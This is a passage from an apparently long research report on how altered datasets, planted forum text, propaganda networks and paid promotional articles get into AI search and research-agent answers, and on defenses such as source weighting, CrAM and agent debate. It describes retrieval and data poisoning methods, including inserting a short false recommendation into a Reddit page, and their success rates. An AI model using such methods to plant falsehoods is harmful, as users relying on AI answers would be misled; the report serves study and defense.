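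Three agents then researched each topic from prompts that didn't mention any dataset. One researcher altered the data and another wrote the prompts, so the copies couldn't be tailored to the questions. The agents downloaded the altered copy in 84% of the 450 runs. The table shows how often an altered statistic or conclusion reached the final report without any caveat, and how often the agent noticed a problem with the data.

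| Agent | Altered result, no caveat | Problem flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.7) | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 31.3% | 11.3% |
| All runs | 49.6% | 6.0% |

The 6% is 27 of the 450 runs. The agent blamed honest error in 23 of them and identified deliberate manipulation in only four. Copies that contradicted the original's finding got through about as often as copies that exaggerated it, so the agents' prior expectations gave little protection.

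Prompting the agents for a critical analysis cut the share of reports with misleading conclusions to 27%, from 61% with the shortest prompt. This was partly because the agents downloaded the altered copy less often, in 77% of runs rather than 91%, and some of those that downloaded it set it aside because it didn't suit the requested analysis. They were hardly any better at recognizing that it was false. Sometimes they missed the altered copy because their search terms were too broad or too narrow, and such searches could just as easily miss the original.

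The agents sometimes found the originals as well. Gyevnár and colleagues describe runs in which an agent had both versions, questioned the methods of the real one and accepted the altered one. In other runs, the agent ignored the original. One agent wrongly stated that the peer-reviewed paper behind the original also cited the altered copy. This last mistake is a particular danger with near-duplicates, because the more closely a copy resembles a respectable source, the easier it is to credit the copy with the source's reputation. For example, if a Garrick article quoted most of the 1891 report, a model might cite the newspaper for a captain's name that the newspaper never printed.

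Runs of this kind are cases of answer displacement with real originals, but the paper does not report how many there were. It also has no runs without the altered copy, so we can't tell how often the agents would otherwise have found and used the original. If they would have missed it in half of the runs anyway, then many of the altered results filled a gap left by the agents' own searches.

Some of the copies added invented figures for years the original data didn't cover. The original data on hiring discrimination stopped in 2021, and the original data on traffic stops in Philadelphia stopped in 2018. An agent that had to report on the recent state of hiring discrimination had a good reason to prefer the newer data, and the original had no figures for those years to displace. The copies on fertility rates and motivation changed existing values, which is more like replacing Tull with Garrick.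 Motivation had the highest rate of altered results without a caveat, at 69%, while fertility rates was one of the two hardest topics to corrupt. The description that attacked the original may account for some of that gap, but the prompts and the subjects also differed.

Even so, this is the closest anyone has come to a direct test. It is the only experiment here that combines a surviving original, a close false copy and a system that runs its own searches. It lacks a before-and-after comparison, a control with accurate copies, and an obscure subject. Immigration and self-driving cars are widely studied, although each original dataset was only one source among many. The agents also searched data repositories through a special tool, so the results don't carry over directly to the ranking of web pages. The study supports the claim that models sometimes use an altered copy even when the original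 is available, but it doesn't measure how often the copy is the reason the original goes unused.

The missing control would be fairly easy to add, since the agents' logs already list every dataset they retrieved. Running the same prompts without the altered copies would show how often agents find the original. The difference between that rate and the rate with the altered copies present would measure how much the copies displace the original.

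A second round of 450 runs tested whether instructions would help the agents. Agents told to behave like rigorous scientists reported altered results without a caveat in 17% of runs. When they were also told to audit each dataset, by looking for papers that cited it and comparing it with related data, this fell to zero, although they still used the altered copy in 40% of runs. Disagreement with other datasets was the best predictor of a high-risk verdict, which is encouraging for subjects with several sources. For the *Hester Vane*, however, comparing the newspaper with a Garrick article would show that one of them is wrong, but not which.

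### False text on a genuine page

Someone can plant a fabrication by adding a false sentence to a real page, such as a Reddit discussion. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) simulated this by changing search results before they reached the model, so nothing false went online. They tested three open tools that run many searches and write a long report (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink), all using GPT-4o-mini, which is a weak model by current standards.

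The researchers asked 176 questions on 11 topics, such as where to eat in Austin or how to cancel a subscription. For each tool and topic, they picked the user-written page that the tool's searches returned most often and added about 13 words recommending something that doesn't exist, leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

| System | Added text reached the system | Reports that named the invention | Same, when the text had reached it |
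|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

In the paper's results, the last column's range of 38% to 51% is the share of reports that named the invention, counting only runs in which the added text reached the system. Across all reports, the share is 22% to 37%. The paper's summary instead describes the higher range as the share of reports that cited the added text.

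These systems had far more genuine text to read than false text. In another version of the test, they read whole Reddit discussions, and the added passage made up 0.5% to 4% of the text they retrieved. They still named the invention in 30% to 53% of the reports they wrote after receiving it. A large volume of true content was therefore a weak defense, at least when none of it contradicted the false sentence, as when no real diner had written that the invented restaurant didn't exist.

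The results varied by subject. When the text reached the systems, they named an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency investment in only 0% to 30%. In a later test with 460 questions about dietary supplements and similar substances, Co-STORM named a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. The altered text reached the system only about a fifth of the time because the questions were more varied.

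None of this establishes displacement, because the genuine text stayed in the search results and a list of recommendations can always include another entry. Zhang and colleagues found that altered reports remained very similar to the clean reports on the same questions, with average vector similarities of 0.86 to 0.89. These scores don't show whether the invention replaced any true recommendations, because changing a single fact barely affects them, and the study compared them only with the similarity between clean reports on different questions. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline. Counting how many real restaurants dropped out of the altered reports would have measured displacement directly.

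The researchers couldn't run the test on commercial products without publishing false text, but they checked which sources those products cite. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's equivalent. The difference suggests that companies can choose how exposed their systems are to this kind of page. But excluding these pages means losing some information, since a discussion forum may be the only source on an obscure subject.

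A question with one right answer leaves less room than a list does for a fabrication to appear beside the truth. Suppose the library lets visitors comment on its scans, and someone writes under the 1891 report that the captain was William Garrick. Both names are now on the same page with the same search rank, so the retriever can't displace one with the other, and any weight the model gives the library as a source can apply to both. Whether the user reads about Tull or Garrick depends on how the model handles a page that contradicts itself, which none of these experiments tested.

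## Audits of deployed search and chat systems

Auditors put questions to a deployed system and record the answers and sources that an ordinary user would get. Audits avoid the artificial document pools of laboratory experiments and the invented subjects of most live-web tests. But most auditors check each question only once, so they can measure how much AI-written or false material reaches users much better than they can show what it replaced.

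### How much of what users see is AI-written

Graphite, the marketing agency behind *RAG Collapse*, produced some of the best-known figures. For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, it collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. It ran the English-language articles and lists through Surfer, a detector of AI text, which classified 14% of them as mostly AI-written. Graphite also turned 100 search terms from each of ten subject areas into questions for ChatGPT and Perplexity. Surfer classified 18% of the articles each chatbot cited as mostly AI-written.

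These shares are smaller than AI's share of new articles on the web. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, Graphite analyzed 65,000 web addresses and found that AI-written articles had made up about half of new articles since late 2024. The gap between this 50% pool share and the 14% exposure share doesn't by itself show that Google strongly favors human text, because the 50% covers only new articles, while Google's results also include articles from before ChatGPT existed.

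The order of the results is better evidence because it involves only pages that Google had already selected. Only 7% of the articles in first place were AI-written. When Graphite picked one AI-written and one human-written article at random for the same search term, the human-written one tended to rank higher. Most of the fine-tuned retrievers in the paired tests tended to rank the AI-written text higher, but those tests compared two versions of the same passage. Google also considers the website, and AI-written articles may appear more often on sites with weak reputations.

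Detector errors matter most when the share of AI-generated articles is small. Surfer wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles published before ChatGPT's launch and missed 0.6% of those that Graphite had generated with GPT-4o. If the same rates applied to the Google results, the true share would be about 10%, not the 14% that Surfer flagged. Among first-place results, the true share would be about 3%, and more than half of the flagged articles would be false alarms.

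In 2026, Druck and Smith reported much higher figures for ChatGPT. They used a different detector, GPTZero, which classified 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited in January as AI-written, and 42.7% in June. The share seems to have more than doubled from 18% the year before. The academic audit *Synthetic Sources?* used a third detector, Pangram, and got a much lower figure. These results are for ChatGPT alone.

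| Questions | Date | Detector | AI-written share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten subject areas | 2025 | Surfer | 18% |
| Comparisons, such as the best restaurants | January 2026 | GPTZero | 41.1% |
| Comparisons | June 2026 | GPTZero | 45.8% |
| Other open-ended questions | January 2026 | GPTZero | 20.6% |
| Other open-ended questions | June 2026 | GPTZero | 27.5% |
| Politics, health and the environment | Published May 2026 | Pangram | 7.3% |

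Most of the apparent jump could come from the choice of questions. Marketers write many pages that compare products and businesses, and most of Druck and Smith's questions asked for such comparisons. For their other questions, the January figure was 20.6%, close to the 18% figure from 2025. The counting rules also differed, since Druck and Smith counted pages that GPTZero labeled "mixed" as AI-written, while Graphite counted an article only if Surfer attributed more than half of it to AI. The two studies therefore don't show how much the share changed between 2025 and 2026.

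The comparison between January and June is sounder, because Druck and Smith used the same questions and detector both times. The share rose by 4.7 points for comparison questions and 6.9 points for the other questions. The overall share rose by only 3.8 points because a smaller part of the June citations came from comparison questions. The increases could mean that there were more AI-written pages on the web by June, or that ChatGPT had started to search differently.

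*Synthetic Sources?* classed 7.3% of the pages ChatGPT cited as AI-written, which is probably too low. The denominator included pages whose text the researchers couldn't extract, which made up 27% of cited pages across all four chatbots. The researchers also tested two AI-text detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text. Each detector missed about 30% of the articles, and the two disagreed on 19. The AI-written share also varied by chatbot. By the same method, it was 9.4% for Perplexity, 14.7% for Gemini and 27.8% for Copilot.

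The 25 most-cited sites, which included Wikipedia and several government sites, received 24% of all citations but accounted for only 3% of the AI-written pages. None of these audits focused on obscure facts, but when Wikipedia and government sites don't cover a subject, a chatbot depends more on the other sites, where nearly all the AI-written pages were.

AI-written text isn't necessarily false, and many pages are partly human work. Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and Amazon, told Axios that the relationship between human and AI writing is "a symbiosis more than a dichotomy." The percentages also leave out falsehoods people wrote without AI.

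### State propaganda and its rebuttals

To measure false content directly, auditors need claims they already know to be false. Many use state propaganda, because fact-checkers have documented it well. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test the broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July, they put the 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

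The chatbots clearly debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. They failed to challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while the search engines failed to do so on 18 of 120 results pages (15%) (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*).

That leaves nearly a fifth of the chatbot answers in between. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, when it actually came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation. If such muddled answers count as failures, the chatbots failed about 25% of the time and did worse than the search engines. But a search results page passed if even one relevant link didn't uncritically repeat the falsehood, so it seems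 fair to pass the muddled answers as well. One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which could have raised the failure rate for search.

The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary links, though they still debunked most of the stories. The test produced 62 summaries, and their quality varied widely by company. Google's appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. The poor average is therefore a weak guide to the quality of Google's summaries, which were the largest share.

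Google objected that the questions were "rare" and didn't represent normal use. Their rarity makes the test more relevant to obscure facts. But NewsGuard's researchers had written a fact check of every story, while in the *Hester Vane* example nobody has published a rebuttal of Captain Garrick. The test therefore shows how well chatbots handle falsehoods that someone has already investigated.

Chatbots can be good at finding such rebuttals. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR about false stories that had been debunked only in Turkish. A chatbot found the debunking and summarized it in English. A chatbot could do the same with an obscure original in a foreign-language archive, if the search system has indexed it.

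When no reliable account exists, a chatbot can warn the user or repeat a false claim, which is a case of void filling. Asked how many people in Taiwan had signed an online petition for the president's resignation, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and related accounts, with no audited count to support them. In a separate audit, NewsGuard found that Copilot had answered a similar question with a false figure of 8 million from AmigoNews, one of a network of 13 fake news sites.

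Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap was mainly due to the Chinese chatbots' frequent refusals to answer. A refusal leaves the user without the truth, but it doesn't repeat the false claim.

### Flooding or scarcity

An earlier NewsGuard audit was more alarming. In March 2025, the company tested ten chatbots on false claims from Pravda, a Moscow-based network of 150 websites that had published about 3.6 million articles. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of their answers, debunked them in 48.2% and were inconclusive in the rest. NewsGuard blamed deliberate flooding. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*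 (2025) explains that, in NewsGuard's view, the network aimed to influence chatbots more than human readers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed the size and cause of the problem. They objected that NewsGuard hadn't published its full set of questions and had relied on obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards. In April 2025, they put 13 questions to each of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, in four separate sessions in each of two cities. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. The answers with these links usually gave some sign that the claim was doubtful.

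The chatbots linked to the Pravda network most often when asked about obscure claims. Three of the questions concerned claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them linked to Pravda. Another five questions came from NewsGuard, and 9% of the answers to those did. The other five matched details in Pravda stories too obscure for anyone to have debunked, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia, and 12.5% of those answers linked to Pravda. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cite Pravda where better sources are scarce, and they took this as evidence against flooding.

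But the counting formula predicts the same pattern if flooding works, since false pages crowd out a few true ones more easily than they crowd out thousands. Links that appear only on niche subjects are therefore consistent with scarcity, flooding, or both. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they consider it unlikely here because the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material whether or not other media cover the subject. But an indiscriminate flood can still fill a void that nobody targeted. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, combines the two explanations by describing falsehoods that saturate fringe websites and then exploit data voids.

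Neither explanation accounts for most of the 21 false answers. Only four used a Pravda link to support the false claim, and the other 17 could have come from other websites, from training or from guesses. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21, while nearly all the links to Pravda came from Copilot. The sample is also effectively smaller than 416, since it consists of 13 questions asked 32 times each.

For obscure facts, the study is better evidence that unreliable pages fill gaps than that they displace true ones. The questions that led to Pravda often concerned details that no reputable page discussed, so there may have been no true page to displace. The study also suggests that chatbots rely on such a site only when a question is quite specific, as a question about the captain of the *Hester Vane* would be.

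### What happens when a true page appears

If the problem is a scarcity of true pages, publishing one should help. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, before and after publishing its own articles about them. Multiple models gave misinformation both times. So a published correction doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though it may make one more likely.

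This test reverses the displacement test by adding a true page instead of a false one. If an answer is wrong after publication, the search system may not have found the article yet, may have ranked it too low, or may have passed it to a model that relied on other pages. The remedy depends on the cause. A publisher can sometimes speed up indexing but can't control how a model weighs the pages it receives.

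Abu-Fadel reports a more encouraging comparison by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers, who studied false stories with little credible coverage. The models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and still rejected 76% of the others. Fact-checking may not explain the whole gap, because fact-checkers tend to choose claims that have spread widely, and those also attract other coverage. Models may also reject propaganda because it is implausible or fits a familiar pattern, which wouldn't help them reject a false name for a ship's captain.

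Companies also respond to audits, which complicates comparisons over time. Microsoft's summaries no longer appear for the failed questions that NPR sent to the company, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. An auditor who repeated those questions in a year would partly be measuring these repairs. Better answers to those questions alone would be weak evidence of how the systems handle questions that nobody has reported.

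### Shops that imitate other shops

Online shopping offers a closer parallel to the *Hester Vane*, because a fake shop often copies a real one that few people know. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots about roughly 151 brands, including where to buy them and what their regional websites were. Podqi counted a site as risky if it impersonated a real retailer, had taken over the identity of a defunct one, or sold knockoffs.

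Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included one, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. Smaller brands appeared to be the most affected. That fits the idea that fabrications do better when the original is obscure, but these figures don't establish that risky sites displaced the real shops from the answers.

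An answer can list a brand's real website beside the fake one, so to show displacement, Podqi would have to report how often the real site was missing and whether answers had included it before the fake one appeared. If the original retailer has closed, there is no real site for the fake one to displace. The same can happen with questions about regional websites, which triggered risky answers more often than some other questions did. If a small brand has no German website, a fake "official German store" may be the only page that matches the question, because the brand's real site doesn't mention Germany.

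An audit could test the problem with facts from obituaries and short biographies instead of with shops. A family may publish a death notice only once, on a funeral home's website, while a copied version with invented details could appear on many sites. An archive's record of a Holocaust victim may contain little more than a name, a date and a place, and an invented biography would give a search system much more text to match. In both cases the true account is short and hard to replace, and the person it describes can't correct the false one.

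### An organized publishing network

Most of the audits above start from an answer and work back to the cited pages. In *GEOHUNTER* (November 2026), Tang, Wang and colleagues started from both answers and pages. They studied a Chinese network that sells generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of writing and publishing pages so that AI systems will use them. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company, identified the accounts that published them, and searched three publishing platforms for other accounts that promoted the same clients in a coordinated way.

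They found 3,755 accounts and examined 1,985, which had published an estimated 466,357 promotional articles. The accounts had very few followers, with a median of nine on Bilibili, the platform with the most data. Over time, more of the articles were ranked lists with titles that matched shoppers' questions. Fixed pairs of accounts also copied headlines from one platform to another, with a median delay of 32 minutes. This repetition could make a model more likely to repeat the articles' claims.

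The researchers then asked nine AI assistants for recommendations in nine product categories that the network targeted, and traced 1,580 cited pages. Network accounts had written 4.5% of them. Counting apparent copies on other websites raised the share to 7.2%, and counting every page that named the client raised it to 20%. The last figure is an upper limit, because some of those pages are genuine coverage. Baidu's assistant Wenxin had the highest share, with network accounts having written 18% of the pages it cited. For ChatGPT, the two stricter figures were zero, so the study doesn't establish that ChatGPT cited the network at all.

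In a second set of 14 questions, eight assistants named the network's client in 52% of 334 answers and a leading brand in the same category in 68%. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance. The assistants named some clients in almost every answer and others hardly ever. Clients with more articles didn't appear more often, which is some evidence that the articles weren't effective, though a few well-placed ones might be enough to get a client named.

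Tang and colleagues call these results associations, since the answers might have named many of the clients anyway. In the first set of questions, answers named the client 59% of the time when they cited a page that named it, and 15% of the time otherwise. The cited pages could have influenced the answers, but the difference could equally arise because well-known brands tend to appear both on web pages and in models' answers.

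One campaign shows more directly how a claim gets into answers. Since June 2024, 188 accounts had published 1,185 articles naming the client, a bicycle brand. Many of the articles described a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" with the client as king. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers, and Gemini repeated it from one of the campaign's articles. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. The phrase is distinctive enough to be fairly good evidence that the articles, or copies of them, shaped Wenxin's and Gemini's answers. It doesn't show whether another brand would have held the top place without the articles.

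The network was less successful against an official record. It had published articles defending a stock-advisory company that regulators had penalized, yet 19 of 25 answers about the company's reliability mentioned the penalty. So a single well-documented fact can still appear in answers despite a coordinated campaign, at least when it comes from an authority and bears directly on the question. The 1891 newspaper report bears just as directly on who commanded the *Hester Vane*, but it is much less authoritative.

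### Why one snapshot isn't enough

Suppose an auditor asks five chatbots about the *Hester Vane* today, and all five name Captain Garrick and cite only the false articles. Those articles may have displaced the newspaper, or the newspaper may have ranked too low to be cited even before they appeared. Both histories would produce the same answers and citations, so the auditor could not determine which occurred by testing more chatbots or asking more questions.

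Even an auditor who reads every cited page can miss the source of a false name. NPR describes a study at Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Most of these unsupported claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

Druck and Smith's January and June collections come closer to a before-and-after record, because they contain the pages that ChatGPT cited for the same questions on two dates. Someone could check which human-written pages disappeared and whether AI-written ones took their places. But it would still be hard to say why, because ChatGPT's search may have changed, the older pages may have gone out of date, and some citations would have changed by chance. The questions were also open-ended, so a new page could replace an old one without either being wrong.

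An auditor could deal with these problems by choosing obscure facts before anyone publishes false versions of them. New obituaries would work well because the family's notice has a known date and usually comes first. The auditor could save each notice, ask several systems about the person every day, and record the search results, citations and answers. Copies with invented details would probably appear for some people but not others. If the original notices dropped out of the results much more often for people with copies, and did so soon after the copies appeared, that would be good evidence of rank displacement. The auditor wouldn't have to publish anything false, but people whose obituaries are copied may differ from the rest, for instance because more strangers search for them.

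## Trials of source weighting and filtering

There are several false articles about the *Hester Vane* and only one newspaper report, so repetition favors the false articles. An AI search system could reduce that advantage by giving reliable sources more influence or by removing doubtful pages before the model reads them. Researchers have tried both, but mostly on questions about well-documented facts, and often with more true documents than false ones.

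### Weighted voting

Suppose that Tull and Garrick are equally likely at first, and that each source is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. A source that is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to name Tull if he was the captain as if he wasn't. With several independent sources, these ratios multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each source gets a vote with the weight

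ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero, one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, and one that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20. The system adds up the weights for each name and chooses the name with the larger total.

| Newspaper's *p* | Garrick articles, each at *p* = 0.6 | Weight for Tull | Weight for Garrick | Probability of Tull |
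|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Three | 2.20 | 1.22 | 73% |
| 0.9 | Six | 2.20 | 2.43 | 44% |
| 0.9 | Six, counted as one source | 2.20 | 0.41 | 86% |
| 0.6 | Three | 0.41 | 1.22 | 31% |

One good source can therefore outweigh three mediocre ones, but not six. If all six articles took the name from the same page, though, five of them add no information, and the system should count all six as one source.

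The last row shows the hardest problem for obscure facts. The system estimates the *p* in the formula, and an obscure fact often appears only on an obscure site. If the system has no information about the library's site, it may give the 1891 report the same 0.6 as an anonymous blog. The three articles then outweigh the report, and counting them as one source only produces a tie.

### Estimating reliability

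A system can estimate a site's reliability from its reputation, links from other sites, or how often it agrees with other sources. It can also ask a language model to judge the site. Reputation and links depend on other people knowing the site. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, object that reputation scores don't suit obscure sources and don't necessarily match accuracy.

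RA-RAG uses agreement between sources to estimate how reliable each one is. It puts a set of test questions to every source and takes a vote on the answer to each, at first counting all sources equally. It then scores each source by how often its answers matched the winning answers, leaving out questions the source couldn't answer. Sources with high scores get more weight in the next vote, and the process repeats until the scores settle.

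Weighting sources by how often they match the winning answer fails when sources copy each other. Suppose five local history sites copy everything they publish about 20 shipwrecks from one article, which names the right captain for only 12 of them. The only other source, the library's newspaper archive, is right about all 20. The five sites win every vote, so they each score 100%. The archive scores 60%, because it matches them only on the 12 they got right. Repeating the process doesn't help, because the sites now have even more weight.

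RA-RAG's formula for the weights makes copying more harmful. It multiplies a source's reliability by the number of sources, which it uses as a stand-in for the number of different answers they could give, and subtracts one. With nine sources, a reliability of 0.9 gives a weight of 7.1 and a reliability of 0.6 gives 4.4, so two Garrick articles, with a combined weight of 8.8, would outvote the newspaper. Giving agreement this much weight makes sense if sources make mistakes independently, because two of them would seldom invent the same captain. Copied articles can agree simply by repeating one source's mistake.

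Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on simulated sources that were right 60% of the time on average and covered 60% of the questions. In one example, two unreliable sources dated a television season to November 2018, and a reliable one gave the correct date, November 2017. A majority vote chose 2018, while RA-RAG chose 2017. In another test, with nine sources, majority voting did much worse once more than four were mostly false, while RA-RAG still did well. But the simulation set each source's reliability separately, so it didn't represent a group of sites that copy all their facts from one article.

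They also estimated the reliability of three real sources by checking their claims against Google News results. For two politicians, the method estimated that 18% and 54% of the claims were true, while fact-checkers found 17% and 61%. For an account that posts breaking news, it estimated 66%, and the true figure was 74%. The method was less accurate on individual claims from that account because fewer other sources had covered them. The same problem makes specialized topics difficult, as the researchers acknowledge, and would make claims about an 1891 shipwreck even harder to assess.

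To save time, RA-RAG goes through sources from most to least reliable and stops once it has found four that can answer the question. If four better-rated sites name Garrick, it never reaches the newspaper, so the remedy itself would cause a kind of rank displacement. The study reports how accurate the answers were, but not how often this selection left out a source with the right answer.

### Counting copies as one source

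Removing near-duplicates would eliminate some of the false articles, but not those that a language model has reworded. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a stricter test of whether sources are independent. It instructs a model to trace every cited source to its "evidence root", the original reporting, measurement or dataset behind the claim. A repost, a paraphrase and a summary of the same press release count as one root, even if different organizations published them.

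By that standard, six articles that repeat one invented story about Garrick would count as one source. The root is hard to find because careless articles seldom cite anything, and if a language model invented the name, there may be no earlier page. The test also doesn't show which root is right. An accurate retelling of the 1891 report has the same root as the report, so it adds no evidence for Tull.

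Language models already discount repetition to some extent. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that several agreeing messages moved a model by less than the sum of their separate effects. It also found that models gave a claim more weight when the text named a privileged source, even if nothing authenticated that source. Anyone who controls the text can therefore add weight to a claim by naming such a source. For example, a Garrick article could cite a nonexistent harbor master's log and appear to have an independent source.

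### Reducing attention to doubtful documents

A less drastic alternative to removing a doubtful document is to reduce its influence on the model's answer. Language models contain many components called attention heads, which control how much each word in the text influences the processing of the others. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the attention each document gets by a credibility score, but only in the heads that contribute most to wrong answers. It finds those heads by reducing the attention to a false document in one head at a time and measuring how far the probability of the wrong answer falls.

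In the main test, each model read four relevant Wikipedia passages and one false article in the style of a news story. GPT-3.5 wrote the false articles, and in one version it also assigned the credibility scores. In the other, the researchers assigned perfect scores. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers to NQ questions.

| Documents and method | Qwen1.5-7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
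|---|---|---|---|
| Four Wikipedia passages | 27.6% | 28.9% | 33.1% |
| One false article added, no defense | 10.5% | 11.9% | 16.0% |
| Low-scoring documents removed, GPT-3.5's scores | 21.6% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| CrAM, GPT-3.5's scores | 23.1% | 25.1% | 30.7% |
| CrAM, perfect scores | 29.1% | 33.6% | 36.9% |

CrAM repaired most of the damage and did slightly better than removing documents. Removal probably did worse because it also discarded useful passages that got low scores, though the study didn't count those passages. With perfect scores, the models did better than they had without the false article. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because some false articles mentioned the right answer in order to deny it, so the models could still pick it up.

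The version with GPT-3.5's scores is more realistic, but it may still have been an easy test. The true passages all came from an encyclopedia and the false ones all imitated news stories, so GPT-3.5 could have told them apart by style. Style could mislead it when the true source is a scanned newspaper and the false one is a polished modern article.

CrAM's scaling can also suppress a true account that appears in only one document. It stretches the scores so that the highest-rated document gets one and the lowest-rated gets zero. If a judge gives the Garrick articles 7 out of 10 and the smudged scan 6, the scan gets zero, and the affected attention heads give no weight to the only true account because of a one-point difference. The trial didn't test this situation. It used up to three false articles, always against four Wikipedia passages, and didn't report results for obscure subjects.

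### Scoring single statements

The same page can contain true and false statements, so *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores each statement instead of the whole document. A language model breaks each document into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "*Hester Vane*, captain, Amos Tull". Another model rates the credibility of each statement from 0 to 10. The system combines that rating with the statement's relevance to the question, keeps the highest-scoring statements, and links them into chains of reasoning.

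The trial used 1,000 questions from each of three sets of questions that combine several facts from Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, Llama 3 8B answered 49.9% of the questions correctly with the ordinary documents and 19.3% after the researchers added one false document per question. With perfect credibility scores, the two versions of ReliableRAG raised the 19.3% to 53.4% and 55.1%.

When a model assigned the scores, the same two versions reached only 40.3% and 32.3%. The first was slightly better than removing low-scoring documents, which gave 38.6%, and the second was clearly worse. On the other two collections, the better version had a larger lead over removal, at 29.9% against 23.4% and 19.5% against 15.3%. The method works, but most of its apparent strength in the first test came from using scores that already identified the false documents.

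Scoring individual statements could, in principle, preserve the true ones on an otherwise unreliable page. Jiang and colleagues hypothesize that this explains why one version did slightly better on HotpotQA as they added more false documents. They used perfect scores in that test and didn't check which statements caused the improvement. Another possible explanation is that some of the false documents mentioned the right answer while denying it, as in the CrAM trial.

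The rating procedure may work poorly for obscure facts. It first checks whether the subject and object are "authentic and established entities", then whether the relation between them is true. A model can reject the claim that Einstein was the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics because it has information about Einstein and the prize. It has no information about the *Hester Vane* or either captain, so it might give both statements the same low rating. The choice between them would then depend on how closely their wording matched the question.

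### A debate between agents

Wang and colleagues proposed a remedy, MADAM-RAG, along with the RAMDocs collection. MADAM-RAG gives each document to a separate agent, and all the agents are copies of the same language model. Each agent first answers the question from its own document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, then summarizes the answers and explains which ones seem sound. The agents read the summary and can defend or change their answers, for up to three rounds.

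The table compares the debate with putting all the documents into one prompt. FaithEval has 1,000 questions with a single right answer and documents that contain subtle factual changes.

| Model | FaithEval, one prompt | FaithEval, debate | RAMDocs, one prompt | RAMDocs, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% | 43.1% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5% | 57.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
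| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% | 38.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

The gains were large on FaithEval but small on RAMDocs, which is closer to real search results because it mixes false, irrelevant and correct documents in uneven numbers.

The design gives a lone original source a clear advantage in the first round, because an agent that reads only the newspaper will answer "Amos Tull" however many other pages name Garrick. In the RAMDocs test with uneven support for two right answers, the debate lost less accuracy than the single prompt did, but all the documents in that test were true. In a debate about the *Hester Vane*, three agents would defend Garrick and one would defend Tull, and nothing in the documents would settle which was right.

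Agreement among the agents would also be weak evidence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* warns that three agents that share an underlying model or sources may provide much less independent information than the number of messages suggests.

Wang and colleagues found that the aggregator made answers more precise but tended to leave out slightly more of the correct ones. They consider this a good trade-off because including a falsehood may do more harm than omitting a truth. That may be reasonable for a question with several well-known answers, but omitting an obscure one, such as Amos Tull, is the problem this report examines.

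### Guarantees that need a majority

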